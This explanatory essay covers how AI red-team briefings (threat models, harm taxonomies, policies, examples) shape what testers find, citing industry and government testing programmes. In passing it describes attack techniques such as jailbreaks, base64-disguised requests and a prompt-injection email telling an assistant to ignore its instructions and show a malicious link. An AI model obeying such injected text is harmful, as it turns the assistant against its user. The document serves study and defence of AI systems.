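# Briefing AI red teams on priority risks, and how briefings anchor what testers find

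## What a red-team briefing is and what it is for

Red teaming an AI system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. With a chatbot, testers mostly do this by typing differently worded requests until the model, for example, gives instructions for a weapon or writes abuse about a religious minority. The name comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists then adopted it for people who attack a network to find its weak points. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the term became less clear when AI developers adopted it, because people still disagree about what it means to "break" a model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it broadly as a structured way for people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks.

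Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online safety regulator, contrasts red teaming with benchmark tests. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts. Red teamers write their own prompts, change them from model to model, and pursue early attempts that look promising. A benchmark's prompts therefore show what it tested, while the content of a red-teaming exercise depends a good deal on what the testers were told to look for.

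Testers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts on contract, evaluators from a government body, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Ofcom collected the few figures companies have disclosed. Meta used 350 people to test Llama 2, about 20 of them employees. OpenAI had 50 specialists spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4, apparently for around $100 an hour, and Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the centre's specialists later red-teamed the released system.

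Software now does much of the attacking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and counted only 38 in which people did the work by hand. But the attacking models still follow instructions that originate with a person.

An engagement is one bounded round of red teaming on a given model or system (OpenAI calls it a *campaign*). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs one with outsiders. Staff first decide which areas deserve attention and which open questions they have about the model, then look for people who know those areas. When OpenAI (2023) put out an open call for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts, the fields it listed included chemistry, child safety and steganography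 (hiding messages inside other messages). It did not require experience with AI and said that even five hours a year would be valuable. In February 2025, OpenAI still counted the network among its safeguards (OpenAI, 2025).

The testers OpenAI picks sign a non-disclosure agreement, get access to some version of the model and receive their instructions. After testing, they submit their examples in an agreed format. OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers each behaviour and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. Staff turn good examples into automated tests they can rerun on later models. For several major releases, OpenAI has also published a summary in the system card, the safety document that a developer releases alongside a new model. Experts told Ofcom that some companies, eager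 to launch, skip fixing what their testers found.

### The briefing, and what arrives with it

The briefing is everything the developer tells testers before testing starts about what to test, why, and what counts as a finding. It usually includes descriptions of who might do what harm to whom, lists of harm categories, the developer's usage rules, and examples. Organisers' spoken answers to questions are part of the briefing too.

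Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* suggests that organisers brief testers on the purpose of the round, the product and features under test, the kinds of issue to look for, each tester's focus area if the testing is targeted, how long to spend, how to record results, and whom to contact with questions.

*ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, an eleven-slide deck from the US standards agency NIST, is a short example of a briefing for volunteers and others who attack test applications. It tells them to interact with the application adversarially, provoke violations and put the safeguards under strain. It then presents three stand-in scenarios, in which one application must not give away television plots, another must respect a user's declared allergies, and a third must not invent travel facts. For each scenario the slides suggest ways to attack,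 such as fill-in-the-blank prompts that coax out a plot twist. Testers should learn the "redlines", meaning the written limits on safe behaviour, and then also try situations that the written test materials leave out. The advice to go beyond the written materials is somewhat at odds with the rest of the briefing, and the same tension runs through the whole practice of briefing red teams.

Testers usually get access, contract rules and the reporting form at about the same time as the briefing, so the four are easy to confuse.

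Access means which version of the model testers can use, and through what interface. Ahmad and colleagues explain that developers can learn about a model's underlying risks by testing a version without safety measures, and see the protections users will encounter by testing the released product. A ChatGPT-style window suits exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers testers into set tasks.

Contracts govern testers' conduct, including what they must keep secret and what they may publish and when. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements with outside assessors, who must submit research for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it offers to pay every assessor and that no payment depends on the result. Briefings can also cover conduct, since Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human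 testers frequently include rules of engagement, a list of things not to do.

The reporting form sets how testers write up what they find. Microsoft recommends a shared spreadsheet with the date, the prompt, the output and an identifier so that someone else can reproduce the example. OpenAI often asks for a category and a risk level as well. Testers normally see the form before they begin, so it partly serves as a briefing. A "harm category" column with eight options, for example, hints at what the developer expects them to report.

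Keeping these apart is useful because any one of them can narrow what a team finds. Suppose nobody on a team tried uploading a picture. The briefing may have covered only text, or the interface may have had no upload button, and a developer needs to know which to improve the next exercise. Outsiders often can't tell. Among the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some authors published their full instructions, some withheld them for fear of misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing any instructions.

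### Four purposes that pull briefings in different directions

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons to bring in outside testers: to discover new risks, stress-test mitigations (the protections a developer has already built), add expertise the developer lacks, and get an independent assessment.

Before OpenAI released its DALL-E image generator, testers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures with what the company calls visual synonyms, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. Stress-testing like this goes faster when testers know that a defence exists and what it should block. Otherwise they can't easily tell a successful bypass from something the developer meant to allow. The target can also be a specific set of requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute attacked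 the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 using malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across all of the requests. Without an agreed set of requests, it would have been unclear what "universal" meant.

Discovering new risks calls for a much less specific briefing, because a developer cannot name a harm it has not thought of. In tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, for example, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which no one had intended. Ahmad and colleagues write that for exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them test as they choose.

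Domain expertise falls somewhere between the two. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. The developer can reasonably choose the field and offer some starting questions, but it has to leave the expert room to go beyond them, because it hired the expert for knowledge its own staff lack. OpenAI's sample questions for each field include a note that the testers should help shape them.

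Independent assessment is valuable because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, and every detail the developer writes into the briefing slightly reduces that value. OpenAI addresses this, according to its 2025 account of external testing, by having outside laboratories apply their own methods. Each laboratory still assesses a particular frontier capability, such as offensive hacking, so the subject is mostly fixed in advance.

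Organisations also disagree about which of these jobs the term "red teaming" covers. In that same 2025 account, OpenAI reserves it for stress-testing specific safeguards and uses "expert probing" for sessions in which specialists judge how capable a model is. Anthropic, in its September 2026 testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, still used "red teaming" for panels of experts who developed catastrophic chemical and biological scenarios with the model, then rated how much it helped from 0 to 4 and how feasible the scenarios were from 0 to 3. Readers who find the term in a safety document therefore need to know which job the testers had before they can interpret the result.

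### Directed testing, open-ended testing and coverage

In directed testing, the briefing names the harms, targets or attack conditions, while in open-ended testing the testers choose what to look for. Most engagements fall somewhere on a scale between the two. Anthropic's early crowdworker study was near the open end, with an instruction, quoted by Feffer and colleagues, to "make the AI behave badly". An exercise at the social media company Snap, described by Ofcom, was near the directed end. Snap paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI image features and gave them a prescriptive list of images to try for, initially about a hundred descriptions, drawn from content that its own rules prohibit.

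A developer can also move along the scale over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, Microsoft began with an open-ended round on the raw GPT-4 model to identify as many risks as possible. Later, as its Bing chatbot matured, more than 50 specialists attacked the application in weekly sprints, each focused on that week's priority features and risk areas. Microsoft's published guide recommends a similar order: explore freely, list the harms found, give that list to testers in later rounds, and keep adding to it.

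Coverage is how much of the space of possible failures the testing reached, and how evenly. It differs from the number of problems found. Ten testers who find forty ways to get the same fraud advice have achieved very little coverage. The Tech Coalition warns in its guidance on child safety testing that a high count of harmful outputs may reflect wider coverage or better detection, and not necessarily a worse model. It adds that 500 harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 from 10 million.

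Coverage is harder to measure than to define, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail. In practice people measure it against a list somebody drew up, often the one used in the briefing, so a team can get a perfect score while missing everything the list left out. CSET traces this problem to the start of the process, when the company organising the red teaming predicts how its model will affect the world. Those predictions inform who joins the team and which scenarios it tests. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage depends largely on how organisers design the exercise, and that an exercise cannot rule out harms its instructions didn't cover.

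Suppose a developer brings in biologists and security specialists to find out whether a new chatbot will help someone build a weapon. They work hard for two weeks and find several gaps, which the developer closes. None of them thinks to write to the chatbot as a lonely person would, one who talks to it every night and has begun to turn down invitations from friends, although nothing forbids it. This example is hypothetical, and developers now test for something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its six test categories for users under 18, but somebody had to think of that category before it could be listed. The question is how much a briefing focuses testers on harms the developer already fears, how much it draws their attention away from harms nobody has thought of (called anchoring here), and how much testing a developer should therefore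 leave undirected.

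## What a briefing contains: threat models, risk taxonomies, policies and examples

Most of the guidance in a red-team briefing takes one of four forms. A threat model describes who might cause harm and how they would do it. A risk taxonomy lists kinds of harm. A usage policy separates acceptable from unacceptable uses so that testers can recognise a violation. An example shows testers what a finding looks like. Developers often mix the four or leave some out. Feffer and colleagues found that some instructions never explain what would count as harmful, while others define many categories of harm. They concluded that two exercises may give testers almost entirely different instructions, even when they test the same system for the same class of harm.

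### Threat models

A threat model describes who might cause what harm to whom, how, and with what resources. Writers on AI use the term loosely. Ahmad and colleagues define threat *modelling* as the process by which a developer identifies, analyses and ranks possible risks. In their survey of attacks, *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) use "threat model" to cover both the risks being evaluated and the actions and information available to an adversary.

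An attacker's resources belong in the definition because they limit what a tester should try. Verma and colleagues sort attacks by the access an attacker needs. Anyone with a chat window can type a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. Planting a hidden trigger in the training data more likely takes an insider or an intelligence agency. A tester playing a member of the public should therefore leave the training data alone, even if the tester could easily tamper with it.

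Ahmad and colleagues write that each area of testing should ideally come with starting hypotheses that answer the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a bank's chatbot, the answer might be theft from elderly customers' accounts by a fraudster who knows their names and phone numbers. A tester who reads that knows to pose as an elderly customer and start the conversation with a name and phone number but no password.

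An appendix to their paper pairs more than a dozen areas of testing with what OpenAI calls motivating questions. For medicine, testers should ask what the model can and can't do in healthcare, whether it has become more overconfident, and whether it invents more citations. For cybersecurity, they should ask where the model changes an attack's speed, its cost or the expertise it requires. The privacy entry has a single question, which is whether the model can produce private information or help someone find it.

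Most of these questions cover "risks of what" and don't specify who is using the model. The privacy question doesn't describe a user, so the tester has to choose whether to play a stalker or journalist looking for a stranger's address, or a customer who stumbles on somebody else's details. A few are closer to rules. Testers can answer "Does the model refuse to give answers that support violence" with a yes or a no, because OpenAI has already decided that the model should refuse.

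Microsoft uses a more complete scheme. The company set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team has since tested more than 100 products that use generative AI. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the scheme, which they call an ontology. It has five components:

- the system under test;
- the actor, meaning the person whom the testers imitate;
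- the tactics, techniques and procedures, a cybersecurity phrase for the stages of an attack, the methods it uses and the exact steps to reproduce it;
- the weakness that makes the attack possible;
- the impact, meaning the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a person's emails. The actor is a scammer, who sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show the reader a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish the instructions they should follow from the documents they are processing. The impact depends on the link. If the reader clicks on it, the scammer might steal data or install malicious software.

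The actor does not have to be an attacker. In one operation, Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. In another, they posed as an average user of an image generator and asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and counted how often the model drew men and women. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an innocent user runs into harmful content than when an attacker extracts the same content, but they say most safety research assumes an attacker.

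Testers can learn who the actor is only from the threat model. A list of harms may include "self-harm", but a tester could approach it by trying to trick the model into describing dangerous methods or by writing as a grieving person. These approaches are likely to find different failures, because a model that refuses every trick may still answer the grieving person badly.

Microsoft's scheme also serves as a format for recording attacks. Organisers can name the system, the actor and the impact before testing starts, but they usually discover the weakness during testing, and they know the exact steps only after an attack has worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards to the routes that lead there. They also concede that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and invite other teams to take only the pieces they need.

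Anthropic writes formal threat models mainly for the most dangerous subjects. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company models what a more capable AI might make possible in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then tests its protections against those threat models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that working with the two governments' testers helped the company find where its threat models needed more evidence. A threat model in a briefing is a guess, and testers who treat it as settled may miss the chance to show that it is wrong.

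### Risk taxonomies

A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of harm categories that organisers use to divide up the testing and sort the findings. It can be very short. Anthropic considers harm along five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. The company describes these as a lens for thinking about policy, with no formal grading. Other lists have several levels. Feffer and colleagues took one from earlier research on AI harms. In it, "physical harm" contains "loss of life", which contains specific dangers. For their experiment, they used step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. A briefing can stop at any of these levels.

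Verma and colleagues collected eight published taxonomies that a team could start from. Many include broad categories, such as sexual content or violence and hate, which suit a general chatbot. A team testing something more specialised has to add its own. Verma and colleagues suggest a category for investment advice that a financial assistant should have declined to give, and one for legal citations that don't support the claims they're cited for.

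With a list of risk categories, a tester who has spent a morning on hate speech can see that nobody has tested privacy yet, and an organiser can assign the remaining categories to different people. But testers can't tell from the word "privacy" who is looking for the personal information, or whether a famous politician's office address would count as private.

Researchers rarely write a taxonomy from scratch. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, 4 proposed a new one and 19 used none. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare, but any gaps in the original taxonomy carry over.

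Wan and colleagues then ran an experiment that shows how such a gap can lead to missed harms. They attacked two language models with the same harmful requests and had eight automatic scoring methods judge the replies. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and judged 48 of them to be successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier with a fixed set of harm categories, missed 35 of the 48. Of the missed replies, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, for which the tool has no category. The effect on people is probably weaker, because a human tester with the same list might notice a fake news story anyway and ask where to put it.

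Where a harm appears in the list also matters. The previous section ended with a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night and gives up seeing friends. OpenAI's 2024 appendix had a relevant question, whether the model had become more willing to form emotional attachments, but listed it under "Persuasiveness", next to a question about making persuasive arguments on sensitive topics. A tester who took that heading to mean political propaganda could easily have skipped the question about attachments.

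### Usage policies and model cards

A usage policy contains the developer's rules on what people may and may not do with the model. Testers can use a category such as "election misinformation" to decide where to look, but many good answers also concern elections, so testers need rules to decide which answers to report.

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes Policy Vulnerability Testing, a kind of red teaming in which outside specialists test the model on subjects that the Usage Policy covers. Anthropic and its partners first choose policy areas and possible misuses, such as creating disinformation or targeting voters. The specialists then write prompts and try each one several times, starting with questions an ordinary person might ask and moving on to hostile ones. They record the replies and compare them with the policy. Afterwards both sides discuss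 the results, identify gaps in the policies and safeguards, and decide what to fix first.

The 2024 post includes two of the ordinary questions, one about which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts and the other about how someone in Cape Town could register for the South African election. The specialists wrote down the correct answers and found that an earlier version of Claude was sometimes wrong or out of date. Anthropic drew up about ten remedies from this round. The testers' work also helped change the policy they had judged Claude against, with Anthropic adding clearer language against using Claude to produce misinformation, interfere with elections or campaign for candidates.

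Anthropic has kept and extended the method, which it calls "a form of targeted red-teaming", and reports more than a dozen rounds on elections alone. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists the method among its testing practices. By August 2025, the partners included specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. According to Anthropic's account that month, the specialists first identify their concerns, and the team then uses difficult prompts to test those concerns against the policy.

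The voter in Ohio shows a limit of usage policies. These policies govern what people do with the model, and someone who asks an honest question about voter ID hasn't misused it. If the answer is wrong, the model's behaviour is at fault. Testers who check only for forbidden uses would miss the error, which is why Anthropic's specialists also needed a set of correct answers. Developers can set standards for the model's behaviour in other documents. OpenAI uses its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and the "redlines" in NIST's orientation slides for testers serve a similar purpose.

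A model card, in which a developer describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short, can also fill this role. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers ran a public contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. No standard definition of a flaw in a model existed, so they defined one as behaviour that significantly violated the model card (CSET, 2024).

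This rule raised the standard of proof. CSET research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, gives the example of a statement on the card that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One offensive answer wouldn't contradict that statement, so a contestant would have to show that the model failed more often than the card allowed, which takes many prompts and some statistics. Shea-Blymyer first tried to jailbreak the model, as he would any other, but changed his approach after talking to an organiser and realising that his real target was the card.

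The rule also depended on what the card contained. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, the organisers' account of the contest, observe that nobody can show a violation of a developer's intent until the developer has stated it. Readers can't tell from test scores alone which uses the developer had in mind. So the organisers wrote a new card that combined scores with intended uses, and made the deliberately over-ambitious claim that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. They gave the 495 participants little other direction except a rubric for judging whether a problem was important, supported by the evidence and in violation of the documentation. The participants filed 200 reports, the vast majority about the card's claims on filtering harmful content.

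### Examples of harm

An example is a sample of model behaviour, usually with the prompt that produced it, that the organisers present as either a finding or not a finding. It shows testers what is tedious to put into rules, such as how serious a problem has to be, how much of the conversation to include, and whether a single bad sentence is enough.

McGregor and colleagues report that many participants at DEF CON struggled to understand what an acceptable report looked like, or lacked inspiration. Judges most often rejected reports for showing one instance of a known kind of failure rather than evidence of a systematic one, and they repeatedly had to explain the difference in person. The paper's recommendations for future events include a report template and a public display of successful submissions, perhaps with some unsuccessful ones too.

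Any briefing benefits from examples of both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, because a list of only terrible ones doesn't show where the problem begins. Microsoft has been working with psychologists, sociologists and medical specialists on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat vulnerable people. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that these guidelines include a scenario with the information testers need to bring about the behaviour, examples that help testers tell acceptable replies from risky ones, and a list of possible harms to the user, sorted by severity. A tester who sees an acceptable and an unacceptable reply to the same bereaved person has a much better idea of the boundary than one who has only a definition of "insensitive".

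Feffer and colleagues found some evidence that examples and definitions work differently. They rewrote five sets of real instructions for human testers, gave the new versions to an AI attacker, and measured how often its prompts got harmful replies from five models, one of which was also the attacker. With instructions that included examples, 21.7% of attempts succeeded, against 14.4% without. With definitions, 15.1% succeeded, against 18.7% without. Their explanation is that an example provides a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary and may make a model more likely to refuse.

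That result has limitations. The attacker was software, and human testers don't refuse a task because someone has defined it. The researchers also compared instructions that already had examples with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples one at a time, so some other difference between the five originals may explain part of the gap. Most importantly, a success rate measures how often an attack worked, not whether the successes were alike, so an attacker that copies the example twenty times can score very well.

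### The rest of the instructions

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's instructions may also cover the model's known capabilities and limitations or the product's features, existing safeguards, how to use the interface, priority areas, and how to document results. Each of these can change how testers use the rest of the briefing.

Telling testers what a model can do saves them effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that large models can often read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, and an attacker can use it to disguise a request. A small model may not understand base64, so testing it for that trick is probably a waste of time.

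Information about safeguards helps testers work out what they have found. At DEF CON, a separate filter called WildGuard screened OLMo's conversations for harmful content. When it detected something, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse instead of blocking the reply, so OLMo could still comply. The organisers had intended a stricter safeguard and discovered the error only while processing reports. McGregor and colleagues say that participants, who didn't know how the filter worked, might have tested better with the details.

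Besides a category and a risk level, OpenAI sometimes asks testers to note how they decided on the level. This is useful because two testers may both write "high" for different reasons.

Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for AI attackers typically open by assigning a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and a goal. Many also assure the model that no ethical constraints apply to it and specify its output format. Instructions for people usually start with the objective. Some organisers assemble the text from set variables such as a rule, a topic and a target group, a method known as parameterised instructions.

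### A sample briefing

The briefing below is for Marigold, an invented chatbot in a pharmacy chain's phone app. It is shorter than a real one but contains all four parts. The sentence in bold directs the testers most strongly.

> Marigold answers customers' questions about symptoms and medicines. It cannot see their medical records. A filter already blocks requests for illegal drugs, so please do not test those. *Threat model.* We are mainly concerned about ordinary customers who mean no harm. They are ill or looking after someone who is, describe symptoms in everyday words, forget to mention things, and act on Marigold's answer without calling a doctor. *Kinds of harm.* The harms are (1) wrong or missing information about medicines, (2) failure to recognise an emergency, (3) encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating, and (4) worse answers for customers who write poor English. *Policy.*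 Customers may use Marigold to learn what a medicine is for and how to take it. Marigold must not diagnose an illness, advise anyone against seeing a doctor, or recommend a product that is unsafe with a medicine the customer has mentioned. A finding is a reply that breaks one of these rules. *Example.* A customer who is already taking paracetamol asks what to buy for a cold. Marigold recommends a remedy that also contains paracetamol and does not mention the overlap. **Spend at least three of your five days on medicines.** For each finding, record the whole conversation, the kind of harm, how serious you think it is, and why.

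The bold sentence commits at least 60% of testers' time to one kind of harm and leaves the other three to share the rest. Without it, testers could divide the week however they liked. It sets a priority among harms that the taxonomy presents as equals, and it is separate from the threat model, the taxonomy, the policy and the example. The example contains no instructions, but a tester may well begin by trying other pairs of products that share an ingredient.

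If the pharmacy chain paid for each finding, the last sentence of the policy might matter more than the bold one. At DEF CON, the organisers initially rejected reports based on a single prompt, then introduced a $50 bounty for interesting ones and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. McGregor and colleagues describe one security engineer who relied on jailbreaks while he was paid for them and was frustrated when the payments stopped. After several conversations with the judges, he switched to demonstrating systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350. The conversations surely helped, but his work closely followed the definition of a paid finding.

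### Harmful output that breaks no rule

Suppose a tester poses as a man who has had a tight pain in his chest and left arm for an hour, and asks Marigold what he can take for indigestion. Marigold names an antacid and accurately explains how to take it. The man may be having a heart attack, but the answer breaks no rule in the policy, because it doesn't diagnose him, advise him against seeing a doctor, or recommend something that clashes with his medicines.

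The parts of the briefing conflict on whether this reply counts as a finding. The man matches the threat model exactly, and "failure to recognise an emergency" is the second kind of harm on the list. But the policy has no rule about emergencies, and the briefing defines a finding as a broken rule, so a tester who follows it strictly would not report the reply. In practice, most people would report it anyway, but a contractor with a quota of valid findings might not, and an automated judge working from the policy would accept the reply.

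Shea-Blymyer's winning entry at DEF CON was a similar case. He asked OLMo to summarise a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation" that he had made up, and the model described its contents. The card did not cover whether people could rely on OLMo for legal advice. The organisers accepted the report because the card described OLMo as supporting all common uses, which was broad enough to include legal advice, and they then added a warning to the card. McGregor and colleagues mention that another document had already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had never seen it. So when testers find a harm that no rule in their briefing covers, the developer may already have a rule that it left out.

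McGregor and colleagues distinguish two ways to write such rules. A denylist permits every use except those the vendor has found to be unsafe, while an allowlist permits only the uses it names. An allowlist that omitted legal advice would have made Shea-Blymyer's finding a clear violation. It wouldn't help with the chest pain case, because explaining how to take an antacid is what Marigold is for. McGregor and colleagues think a combination of the two is probably best, but for a permitted use the developer also has to describe what a good answer includes.

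A policy can also prohibit output that is harmless. Wan and colleagues asked a model for fake news and got an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The reply violates a literal rule against writing fake news, though it seems unlikely to harm anyone. Some of the automatic scoring methods flagged it, while others classified it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could hurt someone, which people tend to merge. In their own labeling, the weight they gave each question depended on the subject. For weapons and hacking, they counted any reply that provided steps, even steps that wouldn't work, but for fake news they required a plausible harm.

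A developer could apply the same idea to a briefing by asking testers to record separately whether a reply broke a rule and whether it could hurt someone. Testers would record that Marigold's antacid reply could hurt someone but broke no rule, and that the pirates broke a rule but couldn't hurt anyone. The developer would see both and could then decide whether to change the model or the policy. Testers would still disagree about which replies could hurt someone. The DEF CON judges found that harm sometimes depended on why a person wanted the information, and that content illegal in one country might be celebrated in another.

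The chest pain at least appears in the briefing, under the kinds of harm, whereas an unanticipated failure is a harmful or unwanted behaviour that no part of the briefing described. For example, a woman might ask Marigold about the same mole every night for a month, although a doctor has already found nothing wrong. Each reply is accurate and kind, and reminds her to go back if the mole changes. But each one calms her for only about an hour, and she sleeps less and less. A tester who reads only one of these conversations will find nothing to report.

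## How a briefing focuses effort on priority harms

The briefing for Marigold, the invented pharmacy chatbot, told testers to spend at least three of their five days on medicines. A tester might ask why the pharmacy chain should decide that, when it hired outsiders to see what its own staff had missed. The case for directing testers rests on four claims:

- Testers have few hours for an enormous range of possible inputs.
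- Some harms are far worse than others.
- The developer knows things about the model that testers don't.
- Nobody acts on a finding unless somebody can connect it to a rule or to a decision about risk.

If all four claims hold, the developer should name its priority harms, the ones it considers most worth testing in this engagement. People have disputed each claim.

### Few hours, many inputs

Using only 1,000 common words, a person could write 10⁶⁰ different 20-word prompts. Nearly all would be gibberish or trivial variations, but that total leaves out long conversations, pictures and other languages.

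Skilled testing is also slow. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) estimates that specialists need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in one field, partly because a biologist may first have to learn how to talk to it. OpenAI's 2024 list has more than a dozen testing areas, which would take over 1,200 hours at 100 hours each. The 50 specialists who tested GPT-4 had between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards alone.

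If testers divide their time evenly, every area may get too little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of protections against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness on the first system, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. A tester who split 40 hours evenly across a dozen areas would have had 3 hours and 20 minutes for biology, enough to break the first system but not the second, and might have reported that the second was secure.

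Testers also need time to recognise what they have found. In July 2025, specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that they at first thought attackers couldn't use. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they realised an attack was possible only after further analysis, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with a dozen other topics to cover would probably have moved on before doing that analysis.

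Automation weakens this argument, because software can make thousands of attempts. Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, an open-source tool that writes variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it lets them cover much more than they could by hand. But PyRIT still needs an objective and a judge for the replies. In January 2025 they reported that AI judges were adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Testers have since started using AI judges in some of those fields. The AI Security Institute uses them to score laboratory protocols written by AI models, after checking in a real laboratory that some high-scoring protocols worked.

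Automated testing is probably less limited by time than human testing, but someone still has to choose what to attack. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, in which software did all the attacking, changing the broad kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model under attack shifted them by about 1.31.

### Some harms are far worse than others

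Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model can serve as a creative writing assistant or summarise patients' records, and that a mistake in summarising records could do far more damage. A developer usually knows how its customers plan to use the model, so it can tell testers where an error would do the most harm.

An hour of testing is worth roughly the chance that it turns up a new failure, multiplied by the harm that fixing the failure would prevent. Suppose an hour spent on nerve agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a failure, and the fix would prevent a million units of harm. That hour is worth 1,000 units. An hour spent on unsuitable cold remedies may find a failure half the time, but if each fix prevents 100 units, the hour is worth only 50. The developer should therefore start with nerve agents. After 200 hours without a find, though, the chance of finding a failure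 in the next hour may have fallen to 1 in 100,000. That hour is worth 10 units, so the developer should switch to cold remedies. Once testers stop finding failures, the severity of a harm is a much weaker reason to keep testing for it.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real model. An estimate of a rare catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would reverse the ranking. Some critics think the field worries too much about future disasters and too little about present harms.

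One defense of ranking harms is that testers without instructions also rank them, by what comes easily or seems exciting. The DEF CON contestants' focus on harmful content supports this only weakly, because their model card had drawn attention to such content.

A developer's ranking of harms can also affect which protections it builds. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but they were often much easier to find for harms other than biological misuse. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. This is partly because companies built extra monitoring for biology, and perhaps also because requests with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying honest customers. The gap may be reasonable if biological misuse is by far the worst danger, but a reader who sees only the biology result could easily conclude that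 the whole system is well defended.

### What the developer knows

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they see the early evaluation results and know how the company built the model and what new abilities to expect. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. A tester without this information may spend the first few days learning what a two-page document could have explained.

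Anthropic has given the fullest public account of sharing such information. In September 2025, Anthropic described about a year of work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The main target was its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the government testers several kinds of document:

- details of how it had designed its safeguards;
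- weaknesses it had already documented;
- its reports on the safeguards;
- detailed policy information, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating replies.

The list of known weaknesses kept testers from rediscovering them, and the prohibited requests and criteria showed testers what would count as a success. Anthropic says this helped the teams focus on the most valuable areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. One vulnerability led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing only that one would have left similar attacks possible.

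OpenAI had a similar arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute, which began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI provided information including its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and details of the safeguards' design, and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says the inside information made the testing more efficient. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute says more generally that both companies' non-public tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations.

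None of this shows how much the briefing contributed. Anthropic doesn't report on any comparable group that tested the same classifiers without the documents. The government teams also had early versions of the classifiers, models with and without protections, direct access to the classifiers' scores and, at critical times, daily contact with Anthropic's staff. Any of these, or the testers' skill, could account for much of the success.

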